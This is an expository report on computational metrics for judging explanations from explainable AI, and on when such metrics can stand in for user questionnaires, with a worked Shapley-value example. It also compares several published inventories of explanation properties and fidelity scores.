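# Computational Metrics for Explanation Quality and When They Can Replace User Questionnaires

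## Explanations as data and the two ways of judging them

Computational metrics for explanation quality are formulas that score an explanation of an AI system's output without asking its readers. They belong to explainable AI (XAI), the part of machine learning research that tries to make complex models' predictions understandable to people. When a model recommends that a bank refuse a loan or that a hospital keep a patient in, somebody will want to know which facts about the applicant or patient led to that output. An XAI method usually explains the output by listing the model's input features with a number beside each one.

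Researchers can judge such a list by asking people to rate it on a questionnaire, or by computing a score from the list, the method that produced it and the model. A reader without access to the model can hardly tell whether the list describes it correctly, but a formula can compare the two directly. Other qualities are matters of perception, such as whether a doctor finds the list relevant to her work. These seem to require a questionnaire, but *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) sorted the literature and found that researchers had proposed formulas for some of them too. If these formulas work, a study could drop some of its questions, but researchers need to know when that is safe.

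### Feature attributions and baselines

The list of numbers is a feature attribution. Let f be the model, x = (x1, …, xn) the input and φ = (φ1, …, φn) the attribution, where φi is the importance of feature i for the single output f(x). A positive φi usually means that feature i raised the output, and a negative φi that the feature lowered it. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that some methods allow only non-negative values.

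Many familiar explanation methods work by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 of them follow the same steps: remove features from the model, record how some quantity such as the prediction changes, and summarize each feature's influence from those changes. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the method has to replace the removed feature's value. The simplest replacement is the feature's value in a fixed reference input x′, called the baseline.

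Many people use a baseline of all zeros, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that this can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. A height of zero, for example, is not a neutral value for a person. If the baseline is the average person, a patient of average height gets an attribution of zero for height. This seems more sensible, but the attribution then describes how the patient differs from the average.

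Other methods average over many possible replacement values. The best known is SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's expected output when none of the features are known, and divides the difference between f(x) and that value among the features. Usage varies, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses "baseline" for an output, either the model's output at a reference input or its average output. Below, "baseline" always refers to an input and "base value" to an output.

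Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how much the method of removing features can change the result. They trained a linear model on data from 442 patients to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, and the model ignored seven of them. One version of the SHAP idea removes a feature by averaging the model's output over the patients in the data who match x on the remaining features. That version gave non-zero importance to all seven ignored features, because matching on an ignored feature still changes which patients are included in the average. The version with a fixed baseline gave them zero importance. An auditor checking whether the model used a patient's sex, for example, could reach opposite conclusions depending on the version.

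### Two explanations of one small model

Even with the baseline settled, two reasonable methods can disagree, and a model small enough to check by hand shows why. Let

f(x) = 4x1 + 2x2 + 2·x2·x3,

with input x = (1, 1, 1) and baseline x′ = (0, 0, 0). The output is 8 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so there are 8 units to account for. Feature x1 contributes 4 whatever the others do. Feature x2 contributes 2 by itself, x3 contributes nothing by itself, and the pair contributes a further 2 when both are present.

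The quickest method removes each feature alone and records the drop in the output. Without x1, the output falls from 8 to 4. Without x2, it also falls to 4, because the product term disappears along with 2x2. Without x3, it falls to 6. The resulting attribution, (4, 4, 2), is explanation B.

Explanation A uses Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The method starts from the baseline, switches the features to their real values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. Because the credits depend on the order of the switches, the method averages them over all possible orders, of which there are six for three features.

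| Order of entry | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average (explanation A) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The usual formula does the same averaging over sets of features instead of orders. If v(S) is the model's output with the features in S at their real values and the rest at the baseline, then

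φi = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. For x2 the four terms are 2/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 4/3, which again make 3.

The two explanations agree about x1 but differ on the 2 units that need both x2 and x3. Removing either feature eliminates those units, so explanation B attributes both units to each feature, and its values sum to 10, more than the model ever outputs. Explanation A attributes one unit to each feature, and its values sum to exactly 8. Another method is to add each feature alone to the baseline. This gives (4, 2, 0), which attributes the joint effect to neither feature. In this model, explanation A is halfway between that result and explanation B.

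Both lists are correct. Someone who wants to know what the model would output with only x3 reset to the baseline needs B's value of 2 rather than A's 1 to get the right answer, 6. Only A divides the whole output among the features. Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value gives the most complete account, and they describe a worse failure of single removals, in which features that carry overlapping information can all receive values near zero even though the group matters a great deal. In an extreme case, a model outputs 1 whenever at least one of two features is present. With both present, removing either one changes nothing, so single removal gives (0, 0), while the Shapley values are (½, ½).

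An exact Shapley calculation can need all 2ⁿ subsets of n features, which is over a million for 20 features, while removing features one at a time takes only one altered input per feature. Software therefore often estimates Shapley values from a random sample of subsets, so the results can change slightly between runs.

### From the model to the clinician

So far the explanation has been a row of numbers, but nobody outside a research group sees it in that form. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues divide an explanation into four elements according to how it has been processed before it reaches the reader. They took the idea from Miller (2017), who drew on philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* to separate three things that people call explanation. The first is a cognitive process, in which someone works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them. The second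 is the product, the explanation that results. The third is a social process, in which the explainer shares the knowledge with someone else, usually in an exchange, until that person has enough to understand.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues renamed the cognitive process "generation" and the social process "communication". They also split the product into the abstraction, which is the content of the explanation before anyone chooses how to present it, and the format. They made this split after labelling published measurements by the part of an explanation each one applies to. Many of those under "product" worked for only one type of display. For example, BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, applies to explanations in words but not to charts. Other measurements applied to any display.

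Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. In the generation element, SHAP probes the model to compute an importance value for each of the patient's features. The abstraction is the resulting table of features and values. The format is a force plot, which, according to the SHAP documentation, starts from the base value and shows the feature contributions in an additive layout. The usual colours, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, are red for features that push the prediction up and blue for those that push it down. Communication begins when the medical staff look at the plot and decide whether to discharge the patient.

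Problems can arise at any of these points, and a measurement detects only those that arise at or before the point where it is applied. A score computed from the table is the same whether the hospital displays a force plot, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular clinicians, illustrates what such a score leaves out. Several participants found the axis labels and units of a SHAP display unclear, and one did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation cleared this up, and most then described the display as intuitive, although the importance values had not changed. Some clinicians also asked for the normal ranges of the measurements, which even an accurate list of importance values does not contain.

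### What a questionnaire records

A questionnaire collects self-report, meaning users' own answers about the explanation. It usually asks users to mark how far they agree with a set of statements on a rating scale, often called a Likert scale. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven such statements, and the mean scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.60. The paper treats a panel of that size as grounds only for a hypothesis.

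Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for general use. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system or process being explained to them. The scale has eight items. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which used the scale with a five-point response format, prints several of them, including "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works." Others concern whether the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, and is useful to the user's goals. Users make these judgements after seeing the explanation in some context, whereas independent judges can assess what Hoffman and colleagues call "goodness" from a checklist, without any context of use. A user who agrees with the quoted item is reporting a belief about her own understanding,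 which the scale cannot check.

For some qualities, researchers want to measure the user's belief itself. Knijnenburg and Willemsen built a framework for evaluating recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues based their own framework on it. It separates the objective aspects of a system, such as its algorithm, from the subjective aspects, which are users' perceptions of the objective ones (perceived recommendation quality, for example). Other components cover the user's experience, such as satisfaction with the choice, the interaction with the system, and the characteristics of the person and the situation. Researchers measure these components in a user study and then fit a structural equation model, a statistical model that estimates how they influence one another.

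In this framework, the subjective aspects connect the system with the user's experience. If a better algorithm leaves users no more satisfied, they may not have noticed the improvement, or they may have noticed it and not cared. The two cases call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires knowing what users perceived. The framework recommends self-report questionnaires for this. Since the subjective aspects are defined as perceptions, a calculation on the algorithm's output can at most predict them.

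Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues kept the subjective component when they adapted the framework to explanations, and filled it with perceived qualities such as relevance to the user's task. They also added a component for the quality of the explanation itself, reasoning that a recommender selects an existing object while an XAI method generates a new one. While filling in the measurements, they found formulas for some of the subjective qualities. Most of these formulas apply to the abstraction, and a few, such as BLEU, apply to the format. They describe the formulas as possible proxies, measures that stand in for the quantity of interest. They suggest that a researcher whose participants have little time could compute some qualities from the table of importance values and question participants only about the qualities that have no formula.

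The proposal is based on a reading of 29 papers, not an experiment, and leaves validation with users to future work. Its computed scores and questionnaire also apply to different units. In the readmission example, the scores are averages over individual explanations, while the staff fill in the questionnaire once, at the end, about the whole experience. A later review, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), applied the same definitions to 82 healthcare studies. It included only studies in which people did the assessing, so it shows how researchers question users about explanations but was not designed to test formulas against users' answers.

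### Evaluation with and without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives an older classification that compares using formulas with using people in terms of cost and evidence. It distinguishes three kinds of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If the explanations are meant for doctors making diagnoses, doctors use them to make diagnoses, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the explanations should be compared with ones people wrote for the same purpose. This kind of evaluation provides the strongest evidence but is also the most expensive.

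Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Participants might see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would produce a different output. Choosing between explanations is a matter of opinion, but the simulation tasks have right answers, so a study can test people without relying on their opinions of the explanation. This distinction matters for any comparison between metrics and users, because a metric might match people's ratings but not their performance, or the reverse.

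Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal definition of quality as a proxy, such as the number of features in the explanation, on the assumption that people handle fewer features more easily. The classification is still in use. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) repeats it from a survey of the field, with faithfulness and stability as the examples of metrics that need no users.

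Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the measure in question. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. The main condition is demanding because it makes the formula's authority depend on an earlier study with human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the question of which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem.

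### Names for the same thing and for different things

Inconsistent vocabulary makes these works harder to compare. Subhash and colleagues surveyed the mathematical definitions in the literature and found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. For example, what one paper calls robustness, another calls stability and a third calls fidelity.

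How accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour has at least three names. Subhash and colleagues call it "faithfulness" or "fidelity". Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues call it "correctness" and list fidelity among the ways of measuring it. This report uses "fidelity", since "correctness" could be confused with being right about the world. If a readmission model relies on the patient's room number, an explanation with high fidelity will rank the room number first, and a doctor will rightly find that explanation absurd.

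Explanation A sums to 8, a property that also has several names. Game theorists call it efficiency, Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and the term for it in DeepLIFT, an earlier method they mention, is "summation-to-delta". Local accuracy requires only that the numbers add up to the right total, so it is narrower than fidelity in general, despite its name. The attribution (0, 0, 8) also meets this requirement, but it is useless as a description of the model.

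"Stability", by contrast, is one word with several meanings. Here it is the umbrella term for explanations that stay similar when they should, and it covers two properties. Continuity means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. If x3 moves from 1 to 0.9 in the small model, the Shapley values change only slightly, from (4, 3, 1) to (4, 2.9, 0.9). Consistency means that repeated runs of the method on the same input give similar explanations. An exact Shapley calculation returns (4, 3, 1) every time, but an estimate from random samples may not. A method can therefore have either property without the other. Subhash and colleagues call continuity "robustness" or "sensitivity". The measurements that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected include one with "stability" in its name under continuity and another under consistency.

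Lundberg and Lee also define a property called consistency, which compares attributions between two models rather than across repeated runs. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, that feature's attribution should not decrease. For example, raising the coefficient of x1 from 4 to 5 must not lower φ1, and with Shapley values φ1 rises to 5.

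## Which properties have metrics that need no users

Papers disagree about names, so a useful list of metrics has to group them by what they compute. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues made such a list in 2023. Of its 30 properties, 18 have at least one metric that needs no users. Two of those 18 describe the AI model rather than the explanation.

### An inventory from 29 papers

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched Google Scholar in October 2022 for works from 2017 onwards with a word such as "evaluation", "metric" or "property" in the title. The search returned about 5,970 results. They read the titles page by page and stopped at page 25, the first page with nothing related to AI, which would be about 250 titles at ten results a page. Eighty works passed this screening. They cut these to 19 by reading the abstracts, and the full text in doubtful cases. Works from the reference lists and a review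 of explanations in recommender systems brought the total to 29.

They then marked every definition of a property and every description of a measurement, and grouped the definitions by meaning rather than by the name each paper used. For many of the metrics, the inventory keeps the names from an earlier review by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. The two lists are therefore not independent, so a metric that appears in both has not passed two separate checks.

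### Properties of the method and of the explanation

Twelve of the properties concern the XAI method or the explanation it produces. The first four in the table describe the method ("system aspects"), and the other eight describe the explanation ("explanation aspects"). The last column shows which of the four elements of an explanation each measurement applies to.

| Property | Meaning | Named metrics | Element |
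|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Similar inputs receive similar explanations | Connectedness; Stability for Slight Variations; Fidelity for Slight Variations | Abstraction |
| Separability | Different inputs receive different explanations | Separability | Abstraction |
| Consistency | Repeated runs of the method give similar results | Implementation Invariance | Generation |
| | | Stability of Explanation | Abstraction |
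| Certainty | The method's confidence in its explanation | Confidence Accuracy | Abstraction |
| Necessity | Changing the selected causes changes the prediction | Responsibility of an Outcome; Sparsity; Deletion Check | Abstraction |
| Sufficiency | Changing the causes left out does not change the prediction | A count of how often the prediction changes when those causes change | Abstraction |
| Correctness | The selected causes are ones the model used | Translucency | Generation |
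| | | Model Parameter Randomization Check; White Box Check; Controlled Synthetic Data Check; Fidelity; others | Abstraction |
| | | Percentage of Invalid Rules | Format |
| Completeness | All the causes the model used are present | Preservation Check; Completeness; Recall | Abstraction |
| | | Rules Redundancy | Format |
| Contrastivity | The reasons set this output apart from other possible ones | Data Randomization; Target Sensitivity; Target Discriminativeness; Sensitivity | Abstraction |
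| Size | Amount of information in the explanation | Total Size or Sparsity | Abstraction |
| Structure | The arrangement lets users grasp the hierarchy of the information quickly | Incremental Deletion; Single Deletion; Covariate Regularity; Chronology | Abstraction |
| Representativeness | The explanation holds for many similar inputs | Explanation Support | Abstraction |

Continuity and separability started as one property. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues split them because a method can treat similar inputs alike and still fail to distinguish different ones. For example, a method that returned (4, 3, 1) for every patient would have perfect continuity and no separability. The case for including certainty is weaker. They kept it because the papers recommended that systems tell users when to trust an output, but they admitted that nobody had a proven way to compute it.

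Correctness and completeness are analogous to precision and recall, two standard scores for classifiers. Suppose a readmission model uses age, previous visits and room number, and the explanation lists age and sex. The model used one of the two listed features, so correctness is 1/2. The explanation lists one of the three features the model used, so completeness is 1/3. For most real models, nobody has the true list of features, so measuring fidelity requires more elaborate formulas.

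Size looks like the easiest property to compute, but it too has several formulas. A larger review from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, lists, among others, the number of non-zero values, the number of values above a threshold, and the entropy of the values. The two explanations of the small model, A = (4, 3, 1) and B = (4, 4, 2), show how these can disagree. Both have three non-zero values, so the first count gives a tie. With a threshold of 1.5, A has two important features and B has three. For the entropy, each value is divided by the total to give a share pi, and

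H = −Σ pi log2 pi.

This gives 1.41 for A and 1.52 for B, where three equal values would give the maximum of 1.58. By this formula, A is slightly more concentrated and so slightly simpler. Whether A counts as the shorter explanation depends on the formula and, for the second formula, on the threshold someone chooses.

A common way to score contrastivity is to explain the same input for two different outputs and measure how similar the explanations are. The explanation for "car" should highlight different parts of a photograph from the explanation for "dog". Dembinsky and colleagues found studies that also do this with two-class models, where the result can be uninformative. If a model outputs probabilities of readmission and no readmission that add up to 1, the Shapley values for one are those for the other with the signs reversed. The rank correlation between the two lists is then −1 for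 every patient, however good or bad the explanation is.

### The seven perceived qualities

The next component of the inventory holds the perceived qualities, for which the original recommender framework recommends questionnaires.

| Perceived quality | Meaning | Metrics without users | Measured with users by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation power | The selected causes make the user understand the model's reasons | Sensitivity Axiom | Questionnaire |
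| Form of cognitive chunks | Meaning and structure of the pieces of information | Covariate Homogeneity; at the format level BLEU, METEOR and Perceptual Realism | Perceived Homogeneity |
| Information expectedness | How far the information surprises the user | Alignment with Domain Knowledge | Questionnaire |
| Relevance to the task | Usefulness for the user's task | Pragmatism; Attribute Costs | Questionnaire |
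| Perceived model competence | The user's impression of how well the model can do the task | None | Questionnaire |
| Cognitive load | Effort the user has to make | None | NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire |
| Alignment with situational context | Fit with the circumstances of use | None | Goodness checklist |

Four of the seven properties have at least one metric at the abstraction level. Such a metric needs a substitute for the user's judgement. For information expectedness, it compares the explanation with established knowledge of the field, which may differ from what a particular doctor expects. Relevance to the task has only two named metrics at this level, and the other three properties have only one each.

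The three qualities without a metric depend heavily on things that are not in the table of importance values. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues give the example that nobody can use a complex visualization properly under time pressure. The importance values are the same in a quiet office and a crowded emergency department, so a formula applied to them gives the same result in both.

The remaining nine properties concern the user's experience (satisfaction, trust, understanding, usefulness, controllability and curiosity) and the interaction with the system (efficiency, performance and reliance). The inventory lists measurements for these only at the communication level, when people use the explanation. Some of these measurements don't require a questionnaire. A researcher can time the task, count the user's actions, track eye movements or check how many decisions were right.

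Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues do link these properties to the ones with formulas. For instance, higher continuity may increase trust, and too little or too much information reduces curiosity. They took some of these links from the literature and inferred others from the definitions, and they present them all as hypotheses for a statistical model of the user's experience. A continuity score therefore cannot replace a measurement of trust, and a lower size score is not always better.

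Across the two tables, only five properties have both a formula and a measurement from users: the four perceived qualities and structure, which also has a questionnaire. These are the only properties for which the inventory offers a direct replacement for asking users. The number is low partly because the inventory excluded any proposal for questioning users that did not include the questions.

### Other inventories

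Other researchers have drawn up quite different lists. Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. Reviewers who try to condense the field have to decide which of these properties are the same, which are worth keeping, and which describe the explanation at all.

Nauta and colleagues reduced them to twelve, called the Co-12 properties because their names all begin with "Co". Six concern the explanation's content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (how complex the features in the explanation are). Three concern its presentation: compactness, composition and confidence. The other three concern the user: context, coherence with what the user already knows, and controllability. Several match entries in the 2023 inventory under other names. For example, compactness is close to size, and coherence is part of information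 expectedness.

Nauta and colleagues also surveyed how researchers evaluate explanations in practice. They collected 606 papers published from 2014 to 2020 at twelve major computer science conferences, of which 312 introduced an XAI method. One in three of these 312 relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing, and one in five included a study with users. Such examples can mislead, and they cite a finding by Adebayo and others that saliency maps, which mark the important parts of an image, can look very similar to the output of an edge detector. An edge detector traces outlines without using any information from the model, yet its output would persuade a reader who expects the model to rely on a bird's outline. For many papers, a computed metric would replace a few example pictures rather than a questionnaire.

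Dembinsky and colleagues cover more recent work. They searched until January 2025 and included 362 publications, each of which introduced a metric or a variant of one. The publications contained over 400 metrics, which they combined into 41 groups with similar methods. Their framework is called VXAI, for the evaluation of explainable AI. In it, they classify each group by the properties it measures, the type of explanation it suits, and how much it needs besides the explanation. Of the 41 groups, 25 apply to feature attributions.

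The framework has seven properties. Two concern how easily people can interpret an explanation: parsimony (it is short) and plausibility (it matches human expectations). The other five are technical: coverage (every input gets an explanation), fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly and three more measure it partly, while twelve concern plausibility. Coverage and consistency have two each, and efficiency has one. Dembinsky and colleagues caution against reading these numbers as a ranking, because one good metric can be enough for a simple property such as computing time.

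Their third way of sorting, which they call contextuality, separates metrics that the 2023 inventory puts together at the abstraction level.

| Level | What the metric needs | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The explanation and sometimes the input | 13 | Size of the explanation |
| II | The model's outputs or internal values | 13 | Similarity of explanations for two outputs |
| III | The model's response to altered inputs | 7 | Removing features in order of importance |
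| IV | An altered or retrained model | 6 | Randomizing the model's parameters |
| V | Data or a model with a known right explanation | 2 | Comparison with a ground-truth dataset |

A hospital that buys a readmission model and has access only to its explanations could compute the metrics at level I but could not test fidelity by altering the model's parameters. The metrics for parsimony and plausibility are almost all at levels I and II, while every metric for continuity needs level III or IV. The metrics closest to users' perceptions are therefore among the easiest to run, and many of them do not use the model at all. An explanation can score high on one of these and still misdescribe the model completely.

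The most widely proposed group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a ground-truth dataset, in which the right explanation is known or assumed beforehand. The 2023 inventory excluded papers that evaluated explanations in this way, although it included a related check on synthetic data from the review by Nauta and colleagues. Half of the 41 groups have five references or fewer, and eight have only one. Dembinsky and colleagues counted papers that proposed a metric, not papers that used it, so these figures do not show which metrics researchers use most.

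They chose the seven properties because each could be quantified without users, and they left out controllability because the only measurement they found for it required user interaction. So it would be circular to conclude from their list that every important property has a formula. They also state that scores for parsimony and plausibility cannot replace people's judgments of whether an explanation is accessible or helpful, and that few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score.

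### What user studies changed

In their 2025 healthcare review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that none of the 82 user studies evaluated certainty, consistency or separability. Their explanation is that these are mathematical properties of the XAI method, which researchers should check before recruiting participants. Only one study evaluated correctness, and it used a formula, while 31 evaluated trust.

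Five of the studies did use questionnaires to measure sufficiency, and four used closed questions about size, although the 2023 inventory had only formulas for these two properties. In practice, metrics could therefore replace questionnaires for more properties than the inventory's tables suggest. But a user can hardly know whether the model would give the same prediction if the omitted features changed, so her answer about sufficiency is probably about whether the reasons seem enough to her. The review's revised definition of sufficiency is closer to this meaning, because it is about whether the reasons are enough on their own to make a decision.

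The perceived qualities changed most. The review added three: the user's impression of her own performance, how far she anticipated the prediction, and information correctness, which is whether the explanation is true according to domain knowledge. The older list had not separated an explanation's correctness from its match with the user's expectations. An explanation of an X-ray can label the anatomy accurately and still base the diagnosis on features that the radiologist did not expect. A formula that compares explanations with domain knowledge could measure either property. Four studies used abstraction-level metrics for information correctness, and three of them also used closed questions.

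The review also changed the 2023 definition of explanation power, from whether the selected causes help the user understand the model's reasons to whether they can make the user accept the prediction. Six studies measured this acceptance by how much users changed their own predictions after seeing the explanation. The only formula listed for the old definition, the Sensitivity Axiom, checks how importance values respond to changes in the features, which has no obvious connection with persuasion. If the new definition stands, explanation power, one of the four perceived qualities, will no longer have a proxy.

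Other additions include users' confidence in their decisions, their intention to use explanations in future, and how far they agree with one another. The review split understanding into understanding the explanation and understanding the model's behaviour, since users can find a chart easy to read and still not know how the model works. It also merged continuity into representativeness because both concern similar explanations for similar cases, though its final table still lists the two separately, with the same three studies beside each.

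### One metric under several properties

Each inventory defines its own properties, so the same calculation can appear under different names. Incremental deletion removes features in order of importance and records how the model's output changes. The 2023 inventory lists it as a metric for structure, which is how information is organized for users. Dembinsky and colleagues call their corresponding group "Guided Perturbation Fidelity". Fidelity is the better description because the calculation concerns the model's behaviour and involves no reader or layout. A researcher who chose it from the 2023 list to replace questions about organization would not be measuring organization.

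The inventories also disagree about how to classify the requirement that different inputs or outputs receive different explanations. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues call this separability when the inputs differ and contrastivity when the outputs differ, and they count neither as a perceived quality. Dembinsky and colleagues put both under plausibility because people expect explanations to differ in these cases, although they add that separability partly measures fidelity. The same metric, the fraction of explanations that are distinct, could therefore be used as a technical test in one study and as a substitute for human judgement in another.

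Sparsity appears twice in the 2023 inventory, under necessity and under size. Dembinsky and colleagues treat the number of features changed in a counterfactual, an altered input that leads to a different prediction, as evidence of both parsimony and plausibility. Translucency, the degree to which a method needs access to the model's internals, is a measure of correctness in one list and an aspect of efficiency in the other. Besides its game-theoretic meaning, "efficiency" refers in VXAI to computing time and the range of models a method can handle, and in the 2023 inventory to the speed at which users complete a task.

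The disagreement that matters most for questionnaires is over relevance to the task. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list Pragmatism as a metric for it and cite Nauta and colleagues, whose corresponding property is context. Dembinsky and colleagues left context out of their framework because they judged that plausibility covers most of it, and that the rest depends on specific users' needs and is too subjective for any proxy to measure.

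## How fidelity to the model is scored

Most fidelity metrics use perturbation. The researcher changes the input, runs the model again, and compares the new output with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. The metrics differ mainly in which features are changed and what should then happen to the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, wrote eight of these metrics in a common notation, which the formulas below simplify.

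Let S be a set of features. Write x∖S for the input after the features in S have gone back to their baseline values, and x[S] for the input in which only the features in S keep their real values. Resetting S lowers the output by

Δ(S) = f(x) − f(x∖S).

For a classifier, f is the score, such as a probability, that the model gives to the class it predicted for x. That class stays fixed even if the model would predict a different one for the altered input.

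### Whether the values predict changes in the output

A feature attribution consists of numbers, so one test is whether those numbers predict how far the output moves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this into a score called infidelity:

INFD(φ) = mean of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

I is a perturbation subtracted from the input, and the mean is taken over a distribution of perturbations the researcher chooses. The term φ·I is the change in the model's output that the explanation implies, and the square brackets hold the actual change. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

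The formula treats φi as a rate, the change in output per unit of feature i. Shapley values are already total contributions, and multiplying them by I is a mistake. Suppose a patient is 60, the baseline age is 40, and age contributes 0.2 to the output. The implied change from resetting age is 0.2, but the formula applied literally gives 0.2 × 20 = 4. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately for this reason. For contributions, the score becomes

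mean over S of (Σ φi − Δ(S))²,

where the inner sum runs over the features in S.

The model f(x) = 4x1 + 2x2 + 2·x2·x3, with an input of ones and a baseline of zeros, shows how much the fidelity score depends on the choice of S. Explanation A uses the Shapley values (4, 3, 1), and explanation B uses the single-removal values (4, 4, 2).

| Features reset | Actual fall | Fall implied by A | Fall implied by B |
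|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| x3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x1, x2 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| x1, x3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| x2, x3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

If the researcher resets one feature at a time, A has a mean squared error of (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3 and B has an error of 0. With pairs, A again has 2/3, but B has (0 + 0 + 4)/3 = 4/3. Resetting all three features gives 0 for A and 4 for B. B is therefore the better explanation when one feature is reset, and A is better for pairs and the whole set, even though neither the explanations nor the model changed between tests. B counts the 2 units that depend on both x2 and x3 once for each feature, which causes an error only when both are reset together.

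Yeh and colleagues proved that the best explanation depends on the perturbation, and that several familiar methods are optimal for some choice of it. If the perturbation resets one feature at a time, the optimum is the single-removal explanation, which is B here. If it changes one feature by a tiny amount, the optimum is the gradient, the model's rate of change in each feature, which at x is also (4, 4, 2). If it always resets everything, any attribution with the right total is optimal, so A and the useless attribution (0, 0, 8) both score 0.

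The Shapley values have the lowest infidelity under a particular weighting of the subsets. With three features, the weighting counts single and paired removals equally and becomes infinite for the removal of all three, which forces the values to add up to the total. Without this requirement, A and B would tie, with an error of 2/3 each over the six single and paired removals. The list (4.4, 3.4, 1.4) would have the lowest error, about 0.27. It gives x1 a value of 4.4, even though removing x1 lowers the output by exactly 4 whatever the other features do. The list with the lowest infidelity can therefore include a wrong value for one feature, because that error allows smaller errors elsewhere.

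Faithfulness correlation replaces the squared error with a Pearson correlation between Σ φi and Δ(S), computed over many sets S of one fixed size. In the small model, the ranking of A and B reverses in the same way. With single features, B has a correlation of 1 and A has 0.94. With pairs, A has 0.98 and B has 0.87. With all three features, only one set is possible, so the correlation is undefined.

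A correlation does not depend on scale. Doubling every value in A to (8, 6, 2) leaves the correlation unchanged, while the mean squared error for single removals rises from 2/3 to 20/3. This is acceptable if readers only compare features with one another, but misleading if they take a value of 8 to mean that the output would fall by 8.

### Whether disturbing the top features moves the output

Readers often see only the first few features, or a highlighted passage of text. Such a selected set is called a rationale, R. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls without it:

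COMP(R) = f(x) − f(x∖R).

A higher score is better. Both A and B have x1 and x2 as their top two features, and resetting those brings the output from 8 to 0, so both score 8. The metric uses only the set of selected features, so two lists that select the same ones get the same score, however different their numbers are. Longer rationales also tend to score higher. In the small model, a rationale that lists every feature gets the maximum of 8 but gives the reader no information. A fair comparison needs rationales of equal length or an average over several lengths. One version for text averages the score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words or word fragments.

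Deletion curves apply the same idea to a whole ranking. The researcher removes features from the most to the least important and records the output at the start and after each removal. With A's ranking, the outputs are 8, 4, 0 and 0. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, and two common summaries measure this. The deletion score is the area under the curve, so smaller is better. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall from the original output, including the initial fall of 0, so larger is better. The AOPC is (0 + 4 + 8 + 8)/4 = 5 for A's ranking and (0 + 2 + 4 + 8)/4 = 3.5 for the reverse ranking. These metrics come from image classification, where the AOPC experiments replaced square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values and the deletion score set pixels to zero.

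The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the top k features instead of removing them, and averages the absolute change in the output. The absolute value matters when a top-ranked feature holds the output down. If removing that feature raises the output by 3, comprehensiveness is −3, which is worse than the score for a feature with no effect. PGI would count a rise of 3 in the explanation's favour, just like a fall of 3.

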